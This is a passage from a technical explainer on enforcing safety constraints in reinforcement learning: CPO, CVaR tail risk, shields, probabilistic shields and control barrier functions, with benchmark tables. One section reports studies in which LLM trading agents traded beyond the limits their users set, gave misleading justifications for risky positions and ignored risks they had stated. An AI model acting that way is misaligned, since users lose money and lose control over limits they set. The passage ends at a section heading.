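Here *x* is the proposed change to the policy's parameters, and *g* and *b* describe how reward and cost respond to small changes. The number *c* is the current average cost minus the budget. The last condition limits how much the policy's behaviour can change in one update, as measured using *H*. If the budget is $50 and the current cost is $40, then *c* is −10, and only updates predicted to raise the cost by $10 or less are allowed.

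The program then tests the proposed update against its estimates and shortens the step until the conditions hold. When no permitted step can bring the cost within the budget, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

The theory behind CPO bounds how much rewards and costs can differ between two similar policies, which is why the updates have to be small. In practice the program estimates *g* and *b* from samples and treats curved functions as straight lines, so an update can still break the constraint. CPO also checks changes to the policy rather than individual actions, so a policy that has passed every check can still propose a $444 billion order.

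Early comparisons did not favour CPO. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did at least as well as CPO on these tasks. *GUARD* (2023) found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while CPO and related methods sacrificed safety to keep rewards high, especially with complicated robots. *SteinGate* (2026) reported that standard CPO's constraint cost stayed close to or above the limit during training on four tasks.

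### Average performance in 2026

Faster simulators have made much longer tests possible. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They repeated each 500-million-step run with ten random starting points. A method passed if the average cost of its final policies was below 25.

The table gives the number of passes out of 24, along with results for the easiest version of Point Push, in which a robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards.

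| Method | How it treats cost | Passes out of 24 | Point Push reward | Point Push cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 64.5 | 227.7 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed rate | 12 | 26.9 | 150.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 23 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts a multiplier with the PID rule | 19 | 17.2 | 19.9 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is over budget | 17 | 47.7 | 26.7 |
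| FOCOPS | Limits cost and the size of each update, as CPO does, with a cheaper calculation | 20 | 64.3 | 24.4 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 17.3 | 25.0 |
| Sauté | Tells the policy how much budget remains | 6 | 41.7 | 244.3 |

Methods that adjust to the budget mostly did better than a fixed penalty. PPO-Lagrangian failed only once, with an average cost of 25.3. However, the pass count does not distinguish near misses from large overruns. PPO-PID failed four tasks at the middle level with costs between 25.2 and 26.5, while Sauté's cost on Point Push was almost ten times the budget.

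When PPO-Lagrangian was safe, it often earned low rewards, partly because of its settings. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced how much PPO can change the policy in one update, the method's reward on Point Push rose from about 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just under 25. A builder who compares methods at their default settings may therefore choose the wrong one.

Final scores also leave out what happened during training. The researchers tracked four of the methods throughout. On a task that requires a humanoid robot to stay below a speed limit, three exceeded the budget during training, although all four finished within it. P3O learned fastest on average and had the most violations on most tasks.

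Camera images made the problem much harder. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, even when it ignored safety. On the other three, the safe-learning methods earned less reward and still did not reliably stay within the budget.

### The worst runs

These scores are all averages, so they could hide the problem in the trading example. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, therefore measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, known as the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). For the trading policy, the worst ten days in 100 consist of one day with a $4,500 breach and nine with no breach, so the CVaR is $450, nine times the budget.

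Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, running each finished policy for 100 episodes with a cost budget of 25. On the simplest task, CPO met the budget on average, with a cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the highest-return methods, which exceeded the budget even on average. No policy on any of the three tasks kept its worst tenth of episodes within the budget.

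The breaches can also be large. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian policies for a simulated car over 1,200 episodes. The policies exceeded the limit in 20.8 percent of episodes and exceeded four times the limit in 13.2 percent, which is more than half of the breaches.

An obvious response is to train on the tail by replacing the average cost in the constraint with its CVaR, as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes. Tetteh and Fleming found that whether this works depends on the task. On four tasks where simulated bodies had to move under a speed limit, their tail-sensitive method kept the worst tenth within the budget in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth. Ordinary Lagrangian training with a stricter budget also succeeded in some runs.

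The researchers tried four families of stronger constraints in 38 training runs on navigation tasks with many hazards, and none worked. As the penalties increased, the robots nearly stopped earning any reward, yet the worst episodes remained far over budget.

Their explanation is that training can control the tail only if the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. Such episodes were common on the speed-limit tasks. In navigation, safe episodes were either rare or the robot achieved little in them. This explanation fits the results, but the successes all came from speed-limit tasks and the failures all came from navigation, so another difference between the two types of task could be responsible. A limit layer can also measure speed directly, so training worked best on the tasks where a builder had the least need to rely on it.

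*Sauté RL* tries to limit cost in every run. An ordinary policy doesn't know how much of its budget it has used, so the trading agent would behave in the same way after losing $1,900 as after losing nothing. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget *z* to the state. It starts at *d* and changes after each step according to

*z*ₜ₊₁ = (*z*ₜ − cost)/γ,

where γ is the factor that discounts later costs. Once *z* falls below zero, a penalty replaces the normal reward.

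With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy would stay within the budget with probability one, provided that some policy can. Real training uses a finite penalty and finds an imperfect policy, which can far exceed the budget. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, Sauté's results depended heavily on the discount factor. On a simple navigation task, its cost was 100 with a discount factor of 0.95, four times the budget. With a discount factor of 0.999, both the cost and the reward were close to zero.

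*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget into a threshold for the next action and changes any proposed action that exceeds it before the system acts. This moves enforcement out of training and into a limit layer.

### Limits given as instructions

Many agents built on language models receive their limits as text. The largest public record of how such agents trade comes from DX Research Group, which ran two fleets of them in 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes both fleets.

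| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in total, about 100 active at once |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Money | Real cryptocurrency | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000, at live prices |
| Model | One version of Qwen3 | A mix, mostly qwen3.7-plus |
| Timing | A decision about every five minutes | Every 15 minutes to 4 hours, plus triggers that the agents set |

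Users of both fleets configured their agents with written strategies and five sliders for trading activity, risk tolerance, trade size, holding style and diversification.

The two fleets handled conflicts between text and sliders differently. In the first, the sliders mostly overrode the text. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 1.51 percent of their decisions, and insistent text raised this to 3.95 percent. In the second, agents often traded far more than the slider indicated because the text demanded it. Whether a slider marked "low" is a limit depends on the software behind it, though a user may reasonably think it is one.

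The clearest evidence about risk comes from 6,400 positions that the second fleet closed between 8 June and 24 July. A *perpetual future* is a contract that follows an asset's price and has no expiry date. Traders usually hold it with *leverage*, so the position is larger than the money backing it. At a leverage of 5, a trader betting on a rise loses 5 percent of that money when the price falls 1 percent. If losses use up nearly all of the money, the exchange closes the position, which is called *liquidation*.

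A careful trader would normally use less leverage when prices are moving more. Barton and colleagues divided the positions into six equal bands by recent market volatility. Median leverage was 5.0 in every band, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the top band as in the bottom one. Liquidations rose from 0.7 percent of positions in the calmest band to 4.3 percent in the most volatile.

The agents did respond to their configuration. Leverage rose with the risk-tolerance slider, and when users wrote a specific number in the strategy text, the agents followed it closely. They were much worse at adjusting the number to the circumstances.

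One attempted remedy was to have the agent calculate and state its *liquidation distance*, which is how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position. Agents did so in 45 percent of the turns in which they opened positions, and they chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated it. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the others. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the liquidations. Barton and colleagues think that agents tended to state it when they were already trading aggressively. But the result doesn't support the idea that making a model write down a risk will lead it to take less risk.

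A mechanical rule did better. The researchers compared each position's actual result with its result under a *bracket*, a pair of instructions attached to the opening order that closes the position after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain. Results were better under the bracket by an average of 39 basis points (0.39 percent) per position, with an uncertainty range of 21 to 57 basis points. About 60 percent of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation.

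None of the 16 exit policies that the researchers tested made the agents profitable, and the best still lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position. The researchers also simulated most fills, using the live price and no *slippage* (the difference between the expected price and the one a trader gets). This favours the bracket, because in a real crash a stop may sell well below its trigger price, especially if many agents' stops trigger together. The simulation was also lenient because it liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have.

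The bracket also has to be in place before it can help. Over one 48-hour period, a software quota rejected the protective orders for 24 of 35 newly opened positions. Barton and colleagues recommend sending the opening order and the protective order as a single operation.

Time limits in prompts have a similar weakness. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) found that language models often bought immediately after selling, or the reverse. Instructions to observe minimum holding periods and waiting times did not fully stop this. The researchers instead have the model write a trading strategy as code, which then runs without the model. A builder who wants the model to decide each trade could enforce the waiting time in software, which needs only a clock and a record of the last order.

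Instructions are weaker still when a risk comes from a combination of positions. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* reports that, in an experiment with 51 American stocks, models gave company-specific reasons for large holdings in stocks that tend to move together. The external risk layer then cut the positions. Written reports of these interventions sometimes improved later proposals, but the effects varied between models, and false reports could make a model too cautious.

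### The case for training

A limit layer works better when the learner seldom proposes unsafe actions. On the easiest Point Push task, FOCOPS earned almost the same reward as PPO, which ignores safety, with 89 percent lower safety cost. A limit layer that kept the robot out of hazards would have had to block far fewer of the FOCOPS policy's proposed actions. That is a practical benefit even though the policy still enters hazards, because each intervention can interrupt useful work or leave the system in an awkward position.

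Training can also influence risks that build up before there is an action to block, such as the trading agent's daily loss. A policy penalized for such losses during training might hold fewer shares before an earnings announcement. A limit layer could do the same only if someone had written a rule about announcements.

Some harms are very difficult to write as rules. Stooke and colleagues give the example of wear on a robot's parts or its surroundings, which may not correspond to any set of forbidden positions or movements. If the designer can measure the wear, training can penalize it, and the robot can learn to move in ways that cause less of it.

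The designer may not need a formula for the cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers the constraint from preferences and then trains a policy to respect it. On a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task with a budget of 20, its policy achieved a return of 23.4 at an average cost of 18.5. PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true cost, achieved 23.5 at a cost of 20.7. On two harder tasks with the same budget, all the methods had returns near zero, including the one with access to the true cost.

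## Computing which actions to block in systems with distinct states

Comparing a proposed number with a cap does not catch every dangerous action. The server room with its chillers off, for example, was within its limit but could not stay within it. A *shield* is a limit layer that permits only actions after which the system can still keep a safety rule. Engineers compute the shield from that rule and a model of the system.

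Computing which actions to block is simplest when the system has a finite number of distinct states, such as squares on a grid or whole units of money. Systems with continuously varying quantities, such as speed, usually require different methods.

### From a rule to a set of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) showed how to build a shield around a reinforcement learner. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in per second while the inlet valve is open. The learner operates the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

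The construction has five steps.

1. *Write the rule in temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) rules out an overflow. The formula G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds.
2. *Turn the rule into an automaton*, a simple machine with a finite list of states. For the tank, its state records how recently the valve switched. Any violation moves it to an error state.
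3. *Model the environment.* The model needs only what matters for safety. For the tank, it lists which water levels can follow each level, and it leaves out energy use.
4. *Combine the two.* Each combined state pairs a state of the automaton with a water level. The tank has 602 of them.
5. *Delete the states from which the system cannot prevent a breach.* Here the calculation treats the environment as an opponent that picks the worst change the model allows.

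The deletion works backwards from the breaches. Let W₀ contain every state in which no breach has occurred. Each round then keeps only

W₍ₖ₊₁₎ = {*s* in Wₖ : some action leads from *s* to a state in Wₖ, whatever the environment does}.

Deleting one state can leave another with no safe action, so the rounds repeat until no more states are deleted. The remaining states form the safe set, which game theorists call the *winning region*. In each of these states, the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in that set.

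The tank's shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres could flow in.

Deleting actions works well for rules that are broken at a definite moment, such as "the tank must never overflow." A rule such as "the tank must eventually be full" has no such moment, because the learner could always fill the tank later. To enforce it, the shield may have to choose an action itself, and it is hard to decide when the learner has waited too long.

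### A loss budget worked by hand

The trading agent's daily loss limit gives a small example. Suppose the agent can hold zero, one or two blocks of shares, each worth $25,000. A block can lose at most $1,000 before the next decision. The agent can buy two blocks at once, but it can sell only one per step because the market is thin.

The state is (*b*, *e*), where *b* is the loss budget left, in thousands of dollars, and *e* is the exposure in blocks. At each step the agent chooses a new exposure *e′*, which can be at most one lower than *e*. A market loss of anywhere from 0 to *e′* then comes out of the budget. The rule is G(*b* ≥ 0).

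The first round of deletion removes (0, 2), where the agent has no budget left and can sell only one block, so the other may lose $1,000 and breach the limit. Every other state has an action that keeps the agent within the limit. From (0, 1) the agent can sell its only block, and from (1, 2) it can sell one block and has enough budget left to cover the worst loss on the other. The second round deletes nothing.

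The agent can therefore choose a new exposure of 1 only if *b* is at least 1. The worst loss then leaves it at (*b* − 1, 1), where it can sell the block at the next step. It can choose an exposure of 2 only if *b* is at least 3, because the worst loss leaves it at (*b* − 2, 2), which must not be the deleted state.

| Loss budget left | Allowed next exposure when holding 0 | When holding 1 | When holding 2 |
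|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | State deleted |
| 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0, 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

A check of only the next step would give a different answer at *b* = 2. It would allow two blocks, because they can lose at most $2,000, which is exactly the remaining budget. But after that loss the agent would be at (0, 2) and could not avoid the risk of losing another $1,000.

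With a daily limit of $2,000, the agent starts each day at *b* = 2, so the shield never lets it buy a second block. The owner could change this by raising the limit to $3,000 or by having the agent trade shares that are easier to sell. If the agent could sell both blocks at once, an exposure of 2 would need a budget of only 2.

The guarantee assumes that a block loses at most $1,000 per step, and it no longer applies if the price suddenly drops further. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues makes this explicit by counting any behaviour outside the model as a win for the system, so the shield's guarantee covers only environments that match the model.

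### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses. A *pre-shield* gives the learner a list of safe actions. At (2, 0), the list would contain exposures of 0 and 1. A *post-shield* lets the learner choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice, so an agent that proposed two blocks might get one.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a list leaves the final decision with the learner but requires a learning algorithm that accepts one. A correction works with almost any algorithm, but someone has to write the replacement rule. That rule might pick a fixed action such as braking, or the safe action closest to the proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit a ranking, from which the shield takes the first safe action. (The choice also affects how well a policy learns.)

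The two differ in how separate they are from the learner. If the learner's own software applies the list, a fault in that software could let a forbidden action through, so a builder who offers a list should check the chosen action again outside the learner.

### Tests in small worlds

In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and a game like Pac-Man. Computing each shield took less than seven seconds. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In the Pac-Man game, the shielded learner cleared the maze from the first episode.

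The shielded learners generally learned faster too, partly because they did not have to discover the dangers by trial and error. But in a grid world with a moving obstacle, only one of four shielded versions found the best path. That version let the learner rank three actions and did not penalise it for unsafe ones.

The test environments were small, and the researchers could describe their dangers accurately. The tests are good evidence that a shield works when its model is right, but they give little indication of how often a model of a real system will be right.

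Könighofer and colleagues make a similar assessment seven years later. They say that shields provide guarantees during both training and use, and often speed up learning. However, a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" without ensuring that the vision software recognises the object ahead. A restrictive shield can also keep the learner from exploring enough to find the best policy. Könighofer and colleagues describe recent uses in robotics and autonomous driving as first steps.

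### Allowing a small risk

Absolute rules can forbid almost every action. If a block of shares had even a tiny chance of losing its whole value in one step, the trading agent would never be allowed to buy one. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, which has no guaranteed way to avoid colliding with another aircraft that behaves very erratically.

A probabilistic shield accepts some risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* as

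risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*),

where the sum covers all possible next states *s′*. P is the probability of reaching each one, and V is the lowest probability of a later breach that any behaviour from there can achieve. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action passes, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had a 5 percent chance of being blown off course in each cell. With a risk threshold of zero, the drone flew around a building. With thresholds of 3 and 5 percent, it flew between the buildings but stayed a little further from the walls than the unshielded drone. At these two thresholds, it also learned faster and collected more reward than with no shield or a threshold of zero.

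Probabilistic shields usually look only a fixed number of steps ahead, because even a tiny risk per step becomes a near certainty over unlimited time. If the look-ahead is too short, the shield can miss a danger. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) varied the look-ahead in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with δ set to 5 percent. In their crossroads task, the agent commits for 100 steps to either a safe road or a risky but more rewarding one. In their gravity task, it must collect rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it.

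| Steps of look-ahead | Crossroads reward | Crossroads unsafe episodes | Gravity reward | Gravity unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than one that looked 6 ahead. A builder should therefore make the look-ahead at least as long as the agent's commitments, but not much longer. In the gravity results, the agent with a much longer look-ahead gave up nearly all its reward for a small gain in safety.

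### Why a threshold on each action does not limit the total

A shield with a 5 percent threshold can still allow breaches in more than 5 percent of runs. Könighofer and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment, given here in round numbers. Suppose the chance of a breach over four steps must not exceed 10 percent, and at each step the agent chooses between a safe action and one with a 10 percent risk.

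The shield checks whether the agent could still meet the bound from its current state. The agent always could, by taking the risky action once more and then only safe actions, so the shield permits the risky action every time. An agent that takes it four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 percent chance of a breach.

The shield goes wrong because it does not count risks the agent has already taken. Counting them can seem too strict, since the shield would then block an action because of earlier risks that caused no harm. Könighofer and colleagues prefer not to count past risks, partly because doing so tends to make the shield conservative and hard to compute. Their choice is reasonable when the goal is faster, safer learning, but not when the system's owner needs a bound on total risk.

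### No shield can do everything

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield cannot, in general, both guarantee the total bound and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. An absolute shield can do both, but for every bound strictly between 0 and 100 percent, there is a system with only five states in which no shield can.

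In the counterexample, the system moves to a left room or a right room, each with a probability of 50 percent. In either room, the agent can take a safe action or one certain to cause a breach. The total probability of a breach must not exceed 50 percent.

| Policy | Left room | Right room | Chance of a breach | Meets the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on the left | Risky | Safe | 50% | Yes |
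| Risk on the right | Safe | Risky | 50% | Yes |
| Risk in both | Risky | Risky | 100% | No |

If the agent proposes the risky action in the left room, the shield must allow it, because the agent may be following the policy that takes risks only on the left. Likewise, the shield must allow the risky action in the right room. As a result, it also allows an agent that takes risks in both rooms. The shield cannot distinguish these policies because it receives proposals only from the room that the agent enters.

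Heck and colleagues then construct shields with weaker guarantees.

The *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere it did not go. At each step it adds to a running total

(probability of the path so far) × (lowest achievable risk after the choice − lowest achievable risk before it).

The shield permits an action as long as the total added risk stays within an allowance, which is the bound minus the lowest risk achievable at the start. In the left room, the risky action adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, exactly the allowance, so the shield permits it. The same happens in the right room. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it also allows the agent that always causes a breach.

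The *pessimistic shield* assumes the worst case for the paths not taken. It guarantees the bound, but in the example it permits only the safe action in each room. In the experiments, it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

A *saturated shield* also guarantees the bound, and it cannot permit any further policy without breaking that guarantee. Several saturated shields can exist, each excluding different safe policies, so someone has to choose which safe policies to give up. For example, one shield permits the risky action only in the left room, and another permits it only in the right. A third could permit it with probability *p* on the left and 1 − *p* on the right, for a total of 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5.

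Heck and colleagues use the agent's own behaviour to decide which actions to block. Their program goes through a log of the agent's choices one at a time and permits each if the worst total risk would stay within the bound. The order matters because a useless choice early in the log can use up the risk allowance that a better, later one needs. An online version starts without a log and learns from each episode. It permits new choices only after an episode ends, because updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee.

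The table gives results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety. The bound on crashes was 20 percent.

| Shield | Chance of a crash | Share of choices permitted | Guarantees the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | No |
| No avoidable risk | 0.0% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Threshold on each action | 24.0% | 100% | No |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% | Yes |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% | Yes |

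The shield with a threshold on each action had no effect here or in a power-management task with a 1 percent bound, where the unsafe policy reached a bad state 47.9 percent of the time. Across the tests, it often behaved either like no shield or like the strictest one. But in a larger drone task with the 20 percent bound, it kept the risk to 13.9 percent and permitted 91.5 percent of choices, compared with 74.3 percent for the shield built from a log. A simple threshold can therefore work well, but the owner has to measure the total risk for each policy instead of relying on the shield.

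*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that is both "sound and optimal". This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the agent has to provide more information. With each action, it also declares how much of its remaining risk allowance it assigns to each possible next state, and the average of these amounts must not exceed what it has left.

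In the coin-toss example, the agent starts with an allowance of 50 percent. If it assigns 100 percent to the left room and nothing to the right, the shield permits the risky action only on the left. The agent can reverse the assignment to take risks on the right instead. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, for every safe policy there is a permitted one that earns nearly the same reward. This method requires changing what the learner outputs, so a builder can't simply add the shield to an existing agent.

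### When the probabilities come from data

These guarantees assume that the shield's model has the right probabilities, which engineers often have to estimate. If an action has caused no crashes in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its crash risk is zero, and a shield based on that estimate would always permit the action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a range for each probability and assume the worst value within it. If an event has not occurred in *N* trials, the upper end of the range is

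1 − (τ/2)^(1/*N*),

where τ is the accepted chance that the range is wrong. With τ at 5 percent, 100 trials without a crash give an upper limit of 3.6 percent, and 1,000 trials give 0.37 percent. To be 95 percent confident in the whole model at once, the designer has to use a much smaller τ for each probability, so the ranges are wider.

The researchers compared the two approaches on a media-streaming task and two kinds of grid game. Shields based on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Shields based on ranges met it, and their rewards improved as the data grew. With too little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes for each of three training runs, too few to detect small violations. The proof is stronger evidence than the tests, provided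 its assumptions hold. One assumption is that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability any of them can have. This is needed because no number of trials can rule out an event entirely.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect their data in a simulator before training. Brorholt and colleagues start with a model of which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. They estimate the probabilities while the agent learns, and by default they recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes.

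Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 percent, and the threshold is 20 percent. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that might show it to be safe, while an optimistic shield permits it even though its risk may exceed the threshold. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take a random action 5 percent of the time, even if the shield forbids it. Without this exception, the agent missed better routes in two of their five tasks. On real equipment, these random actions would need a separate layer of limits, since the shield does not apply to them.

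Caution did not always make the final policy safer either. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent found a mediocre route early and collected most of its data there. Less familiar routes looked more dangerous because their ranges were wider, so the cautious shield kept the agent on the mediocre route. With the default settings, about 8 percent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, although the threshold for each action was 5 percent.

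### Too many states

The number of states limits all these methods. If the trading agent's shield tracks a $2,000 loss budget in steps of $10 and a $50,000 exposure in steps of $100, it has about 100,000 states, slightly more than the largest model that Heck and colleagues tested. But tracking ten stocks separately, with 101 possible holdings of each, would take 101¹⁰ states, or more than 10²⁰.

The usual remedy is to leave out whatever does not affect safety. The trading shield can track total exposure alone if it assumes the same worst-case loss per dollar for every share. This assumption is safe as long as the assumed loss is high enough to cover the riskiest share, but it blocks some safe portfolios of steadier shares.

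Könighofer and colleagues report that shields can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's tool, TempestPy, lets Python users add a shield to a standard reinforcement-learning program with a few lines of code, but it is limited to small models because it stores every state individually.

TempestPy also requires a model of the system. Pranger and Könighofer generate models automatically for a family of grid worlds, but users with other systems must write their own, along with a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. An error in that function would make the shield look up the wrong state and permit the wrong actions, so the function belongs to the trusted part.

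### States that the shield cannot observe

The shield needs both a correct model and a way to determine which state the system is in. Suppose the trading agent has a loss budget of 1 and cannot confirm whether its last sale went through, so it may hold one block or two. Doing nothing would be safe with one block but not with two. Selling one block is the only order that is safe in both cases.

This approach tracks every state the system might be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, note that it needs only a list of possible transitions, not their exact probabilities. But the number of possible combinations of states grows exponentially with the number of states, and a system with 20 states has more than a million combinations. *Conformal Safety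 Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) adds that earlier shields of this kind covered only rules that must hold with probability one over unlimited time.

A shield that permits only actions that are safe in every possible state can be too strict to be useful. A camera system might occasionally confuse any two positions, and then almost no action would be permitted. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore uses estimated error rates. It starts with a shield that assumes perfect perception and permits an action only if that shield would allow it with at least a set probability.

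In their worked example, the system is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. A sensor then gives a reading that occurs 70 to 90 percent of the time in state 1 and 20 to 40 percent of the time in state 2. Combining the least favourable values with Bayes' rule gives

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54.

The most favourable values give 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the required probability is 0.6, the shield blocks it.

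The method estimates the error rates from labelled examples and gives them the same kind of range that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use. The guarantee holds only if the true rates lie within those ranges. Fog or a dirty lens could push them outside if the examples did not include such conditions. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the shield has to solve a series of optimisation problems after every observation. Scarbro and Mangal found it practical for their smaller models but not the largest. A version based on sampling needs less computation and could handle larger models, but it does not have the same guarantee.

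## Filtering actions in continuously changing systems

A shield needs a list of states, but speed, distance and price can take any value within a range. For systems with such quantities, engineers use a *safety filter*, a limit layer that passes a safe proposal unchanged and alters an unsafe one only as much as needed to make it safe.

### Why checking the current state is too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If *v* is the speed and *b* the braking rate, the car needs *v*²/(2*b*) = 25 metres to stop. When the car is 24 metres from a wall, a check of its position finds no breach, but the car is already outside the safe set because it can't stop in time. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the similar example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

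A minimum distance does not solve this, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. At 40 metres per second the car needs 100 metres.

The system cannot slow a falling share price, and the price can jump between two checks. If the trading agent holds $50,000 of shares and has lost $1,900 today, it is still within its $2,000 limit, but a 4 percent fall before the next check would cost it another $2,000. The filter therefore has to compare the loss the limit still allows with the loss that could occur before the system can respond.

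### Limiting how fast the margin can shrink

A *control barrier function*, written *h*, gives each state *x* a number that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set exactly when *h* is not falling at the set's edge. Some later methods required *h* never to fall anywhere, which is safe but would stop a car from ever approaching an obstacle.

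The modern condition lets *h* fall, but more slowly as it gets smaller:

rate of change of *h*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

Here *u* is the action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, where γ is a constant. When *h* reaches zero, it must not fall any further.

For the car, *h* can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), where *d* is the distance to the wall. If *a* is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes

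*a* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

With γ set to 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has these limits:

| Distance to the wall | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 (may hold its speed) |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² (half braking) |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the proposal by solving

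minimise ½‖*u* − *u*_proposed‖² subject to the condition on *h*.

At 35 metres, the filter replaces a proposal to hold speed with braking at 4 m/s², but leaves a proposal to brake at 6 m/s² unchanged. When the state's rate of change depends linearly on the action, finding the filter's output is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. If there is also only one condition and no limits on the action, a direct formula gives the answer.

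Ames and colleagues report that any sufficiently smooth controller that meets the condition keeps the system in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside, *h* becomes negative and the condition makes *h* rise, which brings the system back. Conversely, they report that if some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded safe set, then *h* satisfies the condition on that set for some α, so the condition does not rule out any such set.

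Finding a suitable *h* is hard. The plain distance *d* would not work because its rate of change is −*v*, which the car cannot alter instantly, so the filter would have no acceleration to correct. The choice of *h* must also account for the limits of the equipment. If a wet road halved the braking rate, full braking would no longer stop *h* from falling. Hsu and colleagues note that existing methods for constructing these functions tend to work only for restricted kinds of system and scale badly to complex robots.

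The theory also treats time as continuous, while software acts at intervals. Hsu and colleagues show that the margin stays positive if α(*h*) is less than *h*/Δ*t*, where Δ*t* is the time between checks. This means the system may lose only part of *h* in each interval. Their calculation assumes *h* falls at a constant rate between checks, so a builder needs some extra margin.

### The trading agent's loss limit

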